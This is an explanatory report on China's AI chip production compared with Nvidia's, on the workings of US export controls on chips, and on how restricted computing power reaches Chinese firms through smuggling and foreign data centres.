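SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's model shows why this would help Huawei less than one might expect. The model includes only chips with Chinese-made HBM and splits Nvidia's advantage into two factors: how much usable memory each company has, and how much computing power it attaches to each gigabyte.

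- In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much memory and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much compute.
- In 2028 it has 11 times as much memory and nine times as much compute per gigabyte, so it produces about 100 times as much.

The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its former size, but the total gap only halves, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei's output in 2028 is 3.2 percent of Nvidia's when measured by memory speed, compared with 1 percent when measured by arithmetic.

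### Packaging and stacking

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028, with four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into each square millimetre, so the remaining gain of about 3.3 times has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Packaging joins the dies and memory stacks on a base with thousands of fine connections. A packaging fault can ruin all the good silicon in the package, and larger packages have more silicon to lose.

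China is relatively strong in chip assembly. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET for decades, and US export controls do not explicitly cover much of the equipment used for it. Huawei hopes to exploit this strength with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of circuits on top of another. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, using layers close to what SMIC can already make.

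Huawei reports that its first phone chip with partial stacking, in 2026, fits 54 percent more transistors into the same area and uses 41 percent less power. AI chips will be much harder to stack. A stack works only if both layers work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Large stacks are also hard to cool. Huawei does not plan a stacked AI chip until 2030, while reports suggest that Nvidia will have one in 2028, built on a finer process.

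These dates may change. Somala and Bye (2026) noted in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei had presented an accelerated roadmap that September.

### Five times as powerful, then 17

The best-known comparison of individual chips is McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that the gap would reach 17 times by the second half of 2027.

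The comparison uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Huawei's Ascend 950 does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8,000. Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 54,000, or 6.75 times as much. McGuire's ratio was lower because it was based on Huawei's 910C, which is more powerful than the 950.

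The figure for 2027 assumes that both companies keep to their roadmaps. Epoch AI calculated a similar ratio of 17.5 from newer plans, but Nvidia's plans for its next flagship, Rubin Ultra, have since become less certain. Recent reports suggest that its densest systems have been delayed to 2028, and Epoch AI now expects it to be between nine and 18 times as fast as the Huawei chip of that year.

McGuire then multiplied performance by the number of chips. His "aggressive" case made generous assumptions for Huawei, with output of 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. He assumed Nvidia's output would grow by 50 percent a year from 4.5 million chips. Even so, Huawei would produce 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's later central estimate for 2025 was also 800,000 chips, so McGuire's aggressive case was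 about right for that year. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is midway between McGuire's central and aggressive cases.

The practical gap may be wider or narrower than TPP suggests. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with the 76 percent implied by its specifications. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed and went back to Nvidia. The gap is smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory speed per dollar. That makes the Huawei chip more reasonable for running models than for training them.

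### Can many weaker chips make up for it?

Chinese analysts reply that customers need powerful systems rather than powerful chips. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times that a system gains computing power as its owner adds chips, and that running costs decide how widely people can use it (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Xiang still called the most advanced lithography machines a bottleneck and expected the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for "quite some time".

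Huawei already sells such systems. Its CloudMatrix links 384 of the 910C chips and has the computing power of about 290 H100s. That is 1.6 times the power of Nvidia's standard rack of 72 B300s, which equals about 180 H100s, but Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips and is less energy-efficient.

Communication between chips becomes harder in larger systems. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but this is not possible in Huawei's next system, which has 8,192 chips. It groups 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a pod, then joins eight pods, so data travelling between distant chips has to cross shared and possibly congested links. Good software can keep most of the traffic local, and some modern models suit this design because they are made of many small parts that exchange short messages. Huawei has not published measurements of how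 well this works. Some evidence comes from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

Linking chips is a good reason to think China can build a powerful training cluster, but it does not give the country more chips. Even on McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 of its 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would produce almost 300,000 racks. Each Huawei system has the computing power of about 23 racks of B300s, so all 600 would equal fewer than 14,000 racks. Huawei seems to be short of chips. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

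### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

In early 2026, China seemed likely to get most of its new compute from Nvidia. According to a forecast from that time, China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s during the year, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal imports of H200s would make up about 60 percent, Huawei's chips 25 percent, and smuggled or illegally manufactured chips the rest. Since a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, and an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, the forecast implied legal imports of roughly 480,000 H200s.

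Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing held up the deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Colette Kress said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but 600,000 would cost $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Either most of the stockpile came from earlier sales or one of the numbers is wrong.

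The forecast was therefore far too high on imports. If each of the ten approved companies received 10,000 chips, China would have imported only about a fifth of the H200s predicted. The forecast for Huawei, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, was too low. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 for 2026 (about 350,000 B300-equivalents), which is more than the forecast's total for all sources. China may thus end the year with about as much new compute as forecast, or somewhat more, but from different suppliers.

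Chinese designers had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, by a count that Chan cited. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that they will take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026. The two figures may define the market differently, and a large share does not mean that supply is ample, since the market is short of chips. If Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong, China would gain two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

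### More electricity, less money

China's clearest advantage is electricity. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap. Horinger draws about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei produces in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, while China added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Much of that capacity is wind and solar, which run only part of the time, but even a tenth of the total would be many times what the chips need.

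Cheap and plentiful power also lets China tolerate inefficient chips. At Horinger's rate of power consumption, China would need about 48 gigawatts to run as much computing power as Nvidia will ship in 2026 (about 23 million H100-equivalents). China might well find it easier to supply that much power than the United States would.

McGuire reported that US cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire attributes the gap mainly to Chinese companies being unable to buy the chips, which leaves them less to spend money on. Unmet demand for Huawei's chips supports this. Chan also mentions a shortage of capital, particularly at start-ups. Revenue data suggests this too, as Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and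 Anthropic combined. If chips became plentiful, money could become the next constraint. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, matching Nvidia's 2026 output would cost about $1.8 trillion, though newer chips should be cheaper.

### What it would take to close the gap

Forecasts of Chinese production have agreed on its rough size, although they were made at different times and on different assumptions.

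| Source | Date of estimate | Chinese output as a share of American |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, a Washington think tank | Before the H200 decision of December 2025 | 1–4% in 2025, 1–2% in 2026 |
| McGuire, central case | December 2025 | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | September 2026 | Just under 4% in 2026, at most 6% |
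| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | September 2026 | About 1% in 2028 |

McGuire and Epoch AI compare only Huawei and Nvidia. This leaves out other Chinese designers, which together sell about as many chips as Huawei, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Nvidia's output of computing power is on course to roughly double each year until 2028, and in 2026 it is 26 times Huawei's. If Nvidia kept up that pace until 2030, Huawei would have to multiply its output by about 4.5 every year to match it, reaching more than 400 times its 2026 level. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's memory makers expand their HBM production 18-fold by 2030, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

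For China to catch up by its own efforts, CXMT would have to expand at least as fast as planned, SMIC would have to make larger dies at acceptable yields, stacking would have to work on big, hot chips, and Huawei's software would have to get much closer to Nvidia's. Nvidia would also have to slow down. A Chinese EUV machine would help a great deal. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, according to a Reuters report that Chan cited, but commercial use is probably years away, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. The balance could shift in the 2030s, particularly if China has such machines by then and American data centres are still short of power.

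Imports could narrow the gap much sooner. IFP estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. With unrestricted sales of the H200, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Both H200 estimates depend on China accepting the chips.

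## How US export controls on chips work

An American company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese customer needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS has revised its chip rules every year since 2022, often to close a gap in the previous version. As of early December 2026, it considers applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China but applies a presumption of denial to much faster chips. It has also just begun to restrict Chinese firms' rental of chips located in other countries.

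### Who needs a licence

BIS publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and gives each type a code. The code for AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment. Computers that contain the chips are 4A090, and chipmaking machines have codes beginning with 3B. An E in the code means technical knowledge.

The seller of a listed item needs an export licence only for certain destinations, customers and uses. For AI chips, the destinations include China and about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo. The controls also apply when someone resells a chip from one foreign country to another, or passes it to a new user in the same country.

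Since 17 November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the embargoed countries, wherever the chips are going, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Nvidia therefore needs permission to ship chips to a ByteDance building in Malaysia, as it would for one in Beijing. BIS said in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that this requirement was still in force.

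BIS reviews licence applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and its rules set the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, the reviewers refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. Switching from one standard to the other can open or close a market even though the licence requirement stays the same.

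### The Entity List

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers usually need a licence to sell a listed company any item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that they could otherwise sell freely. Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

A committee of officials from several departments, chaired by Commerce, decides whom to list. It can add a company by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. In practice, Commerce has a good deal of influence over the timing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that Commerce had not (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). On 23 November, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia,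 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand (Faisal, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, 2026). One was a Megaspeed subsidiary. Malaysia's government then advised the country's data centres not to host or serve the listed firms, so a listed company can lose access to foreign data centres as well as American suppliers.

A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. During a trade truce with China, it suspended this rule for a year from 10 November, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

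### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of the trade. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. It applies when two conditions hold:

- American technology or software produced the item directly, or the item came from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology or software.
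- The item is going to a country, company or use that the rule specifies.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to manufacture it. TSMC's factories use American machines, so the chip meets the first condition, and its destination meets the second. TSMC then needs an American licence to deliver the chip, even though no American designed, ordered or made it. If TSMC ships without a licence, it risks penalties and losing access to the American equipment and software its factories depend on.

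In December 2024 BIS applied the same method to chipmaking machines. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that Chinese factories had kept buying machines made outside the United States, many of which were made with American technology or contained chips that were. Under the new rule, a machine meets the first condition if it contains even one such chip. BIS told exporters to presume that any chip qualifies, because it had found American tools in so many chip factories. Practically every modern machine contains a chip, so almost all of them now meet the first condition.

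The second condition is narrower. One part of the rule covers certain types of advanced machine going to China or another embargoed country. Another part covers a wider range of equipment, but only for companies that BIS has marked on the Entity List for their role in advanced chipmaking. BIS largely exempted suppliers in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries able to impose their own controls.

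### Working out whether a chip is restricted

When BIS imposed the first countrywide chip controls in October 2022, it said AI chips could help China design weapons and modernise its armed forces, and could support mass surveillance. The rule restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but needed no licence because they exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

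In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on a chip's computing performance, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives nearly the same result. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. If a chip's scores differ across precisions, the highest one counts.

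A limit on TPP alone would have left another way around the rule, because a company could divide a large processor into several small ones and connect them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip falls into the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Below that class is another for somewhat weaker chips, which sellers could ship to China only after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer. It covers chips with

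- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay out of both classes.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just 32 points below the lower class's first limit, and a density of 2.9, which is below the second. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 but disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. The unused area helped keep the chip below the second limit by reducing its density.

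TPP does not count memory speed, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it in the H20. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This makes it much more useful for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

### Controls on machines, memory and foundries

The October 2022 rule also covered the machines for producing advanced chips, because restricting chips would achieve little if China could make its own. BIS applied the controls to the production of logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or more advanced, and of denser types of memory. It also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips, even if no American goods were involved. American engineers who serviced machines in those factories had to stop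 work.

A year later BIS added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It also rewrote the restriction on American personnel so that it would not cover people whose work had little to do with advanced chips.

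In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It again based the limit on a density, this time the memory's speed divided by its area. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production. The foreign direct product rule applies the control to stacks made in South Korea. HBM already attached to a processor is exempt because the chip rules cover the finished product.

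The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules for contract chipmakers in January 2025, after dies that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in Huawei's AI chips. A chipmaker knows the design and the customer's name, but it may not know what the finished product will do or who will get it. BIS told manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, which moved the burden of proof from the government to the industry. There are three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on whether BIS has approved the designer or packager, or whether the designer meets certain criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

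### The diffusion rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Earlier rules had required licences for particular countries, so Chinese companies could look for chips elsewhere. The new rule required licences worldwide but exempted much of the trade with 18 close allies. Most other countries would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, with more available to operators that met American security standards.

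Chipmakers objected, as did the governments of countries left out of the top group. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. AsiaOne reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

### Reversals on the H20 and H200

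The Trump administration began by tightening the controls on sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory speed or its speed in exchanging data. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS could do this without changing the TPP formula because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

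In July the administration changed course and told Nvidia it would grant the licences. The next month President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December, after an autumn summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

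BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule that moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is just under them, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, far above the limit. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold, but BIS now also caps memory speed, which had made the H20 attractive.

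An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American users have received in the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to check that the chips are no better than described.
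- The buyer must explain how it will secure the chips and keep military users from reaching them, including over the internet.

For the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the second condition means American users must have received at least 1.2 million. This cap preserves an American lead in the number of H200s, but its effect on China's total computing power depends on how much China already has.

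Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and direct shipments from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring Taiwanese-made H200s into the United States for testing before sending them to China, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff on imports lets the government collect its share of the sales.

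The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so ByteDance could get case-by-case review for H200s in Beijing but not for the same chips in Malaysia.

### Controls on model weights

A company can send a trained model abroad without exporting any chips, so the diffusion rule created a code, 4E091, for the weights of the most capable closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries. BIS left out open-weight models because anyone could already download them.

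BIS abandoned the control on model weights in May 2025 with the rest of the diffusion rule, and its November 2026 rule deleted the code. The January 2026 terms for the H200 contain a much narrower restriction. A company that rents out licensed H200s must confirm that neither it nor its customers will pass weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the application without BIS's agreement.

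The US government has also applied export controls to finished AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for companies to give the government voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Unlike chip sellers, model developers have no published threshold to check a product against before they offer it.

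### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could legally rent one abroad. The chip stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, and the customer in China received only the results of its calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

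On 16 November, amid scrutiny of Megaspeed and chip smuggling, BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A company now needs a licence to ship AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

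Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. Dividing that by each chip's TPP gives about 760 H100s or 220 B300s (roughly three of Nvidia's standard racks). ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, so the threshold is low enough to catch any serious training project. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading chips over several sites, because BIS adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network.

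The restriction also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later offers more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that has to keep buying new chips.

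BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that selects products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares much of the ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. It may be hard to enforce, because chips that rank videos can be switched to training a language model, and an outsider would see little difference.

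A separate part of the rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files certain reports, so chips can go to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but not to a Malaysian competitor's. BIS can add countries to the list, and it warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

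The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to overcome the presumption foundries must apply, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule. Restrictions on five countries and on one kind of customer everywhere have replaced a worldwide system of allowances. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the new rule would affect China much more than adding a single company to the Entity List.

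The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants and on what data centres can find out about their customers. BIS expects them to look for both direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Morrison Foerster describes several of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements as contestable, which matters to operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the text.

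### H200 shipments and bills in Congress

The January policy on the H200 has produced few deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received their 10,000 chips by mid-August, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Nvidia left the chips out of its sales forecast when it halted shipments in November.

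The November rule did not repeal the January policy, so Nvidia could resume exports under that policy if Beijing allowed the chips in. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips waiting there have already been exported to China for the purposes of American controls. They still need Beijing's approval, which it is withholding.

Several members of Congress want to put tougher controls into law. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. As of 16 November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), senators had proposals that would

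- let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China,
- have the Commerce Department track chips to detect diversion, and
- press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplies to Chinese chipmakers.

The November rule already does much of what Lawler's bill proposes, but a later administration could withdraw it as quickly as this one issued it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without prior notice or comment. This let BIS respond quickly to chips such as the A800, but also let the government restrict the H20 in April 2025 and promise licences for it in July.

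## How restricted computing still reaches Chinese firms

By ChinaTalk's count, about half of the AI computing power available to Chinese developers comes from chips smuggled into China or rented from data centres abroad. Renting supplied roughly twice as much computing power as smuggling. Smuggling breaks US law, but renting was generally legal until November 2026.

### Chips resold into China

A trader in Malaysia who sends a restricted chip on to China needs an American licence, but Nvidia and the Commerce Department usually know only the first buyer and may never learn of a later sale. China does not forbid the trade, and dealers there advertise restricted chips openly.

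In the largest prosecution so far, the Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. The indictment identifies $510 million worth that went to China in April and May 2025. Public records show much smaller flows. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

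Any estimate of the total therefore has to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this in two ways. One starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists detected about a quarter of the diverted compute. That fraction is a guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, which would put the true total between 10 and 1.25 times the detected amount.

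In the other method, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the 204 to 12,000 chips that each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for sales that bypass them. The method based on cases gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on dealers gives 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000 by the end of 2025.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers reported implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to 2025.

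| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The figures are H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. All three estimates share data and methods, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, account for almost 90 percent of Epoch AI's list of cases, and nobody has proved that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

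Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records, enough to buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. That figure could be too high, because some of the servers may have held ordinary processors, or too low, because it covers only one route.

### Subsidiaries and rented data centres

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to buy restricted chips, but until November 2026 it could usually rent the same chips without one. The legality of a data centre's chips could therefore depend on who owned them, even if the same Chinese engineers used them.

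In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that their employer had earlier rented Malaysian computing power through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, and that the data centre later asked it to register in Malaysia instead. In such an arrangement, officials see one local company renting from another unless they trace the tenant's ownership. Fortune (2025) also reported that the United States had asked Malaysia in March to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Monitoring shipments can reveal chips that leave the country, but not a Chinese tenant's use of chips that stay there.

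Subsidiaries' purchases are the hardest of these flows to measure. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that entered China, so it excludes chips that a subsidiary bought without a licence and ran abroad.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the maximum that Chinese customers could be renting, which can be used to check ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies without a cloud business, and chips set aside for the leading American AI laboratories. About 9 million remain for commercial rental. ChinaTalk's central estimate would require Chinese customers to be using 11 percent of these, and its highest estimate would require 20 percent. Neither share is implausible, but only the cloud companies know the true one.

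### One officer for Southeast Asia

BIS had 12 export control officers worldwide in late 2025, including two for China and one for all of Southeast Asia, according to a City Journal article arguing for tighter controls. They visit buyers to check that chips are where they should be. In China, an agreement limits these visits to the first 180 days after shipment, compared with the usual five years. The hardware seized in a typical smuggling case is worth more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget. The Trump administration asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget by 77 percent.

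Prosecutors have proved little of the alleged smuggling in court. A plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s, less than 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate. Prosecutions can also come long after the chips have gone. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company well before the indictment became public.

Political decisions also limited enforcement. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that by 11 November 2026 Commerce had added no company to the Entity List for more than a year. They attributed a wider slowdown in enforcement to a wish to avoid antagonising China.

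### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented out their computing power. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia took an inventory of Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for would have more computing power than Huawei's Horinger campus. They may have gone to China, or the inventory may have been incomplete. Megaspeed said on 15 November 2026 that it complies with US export controls.

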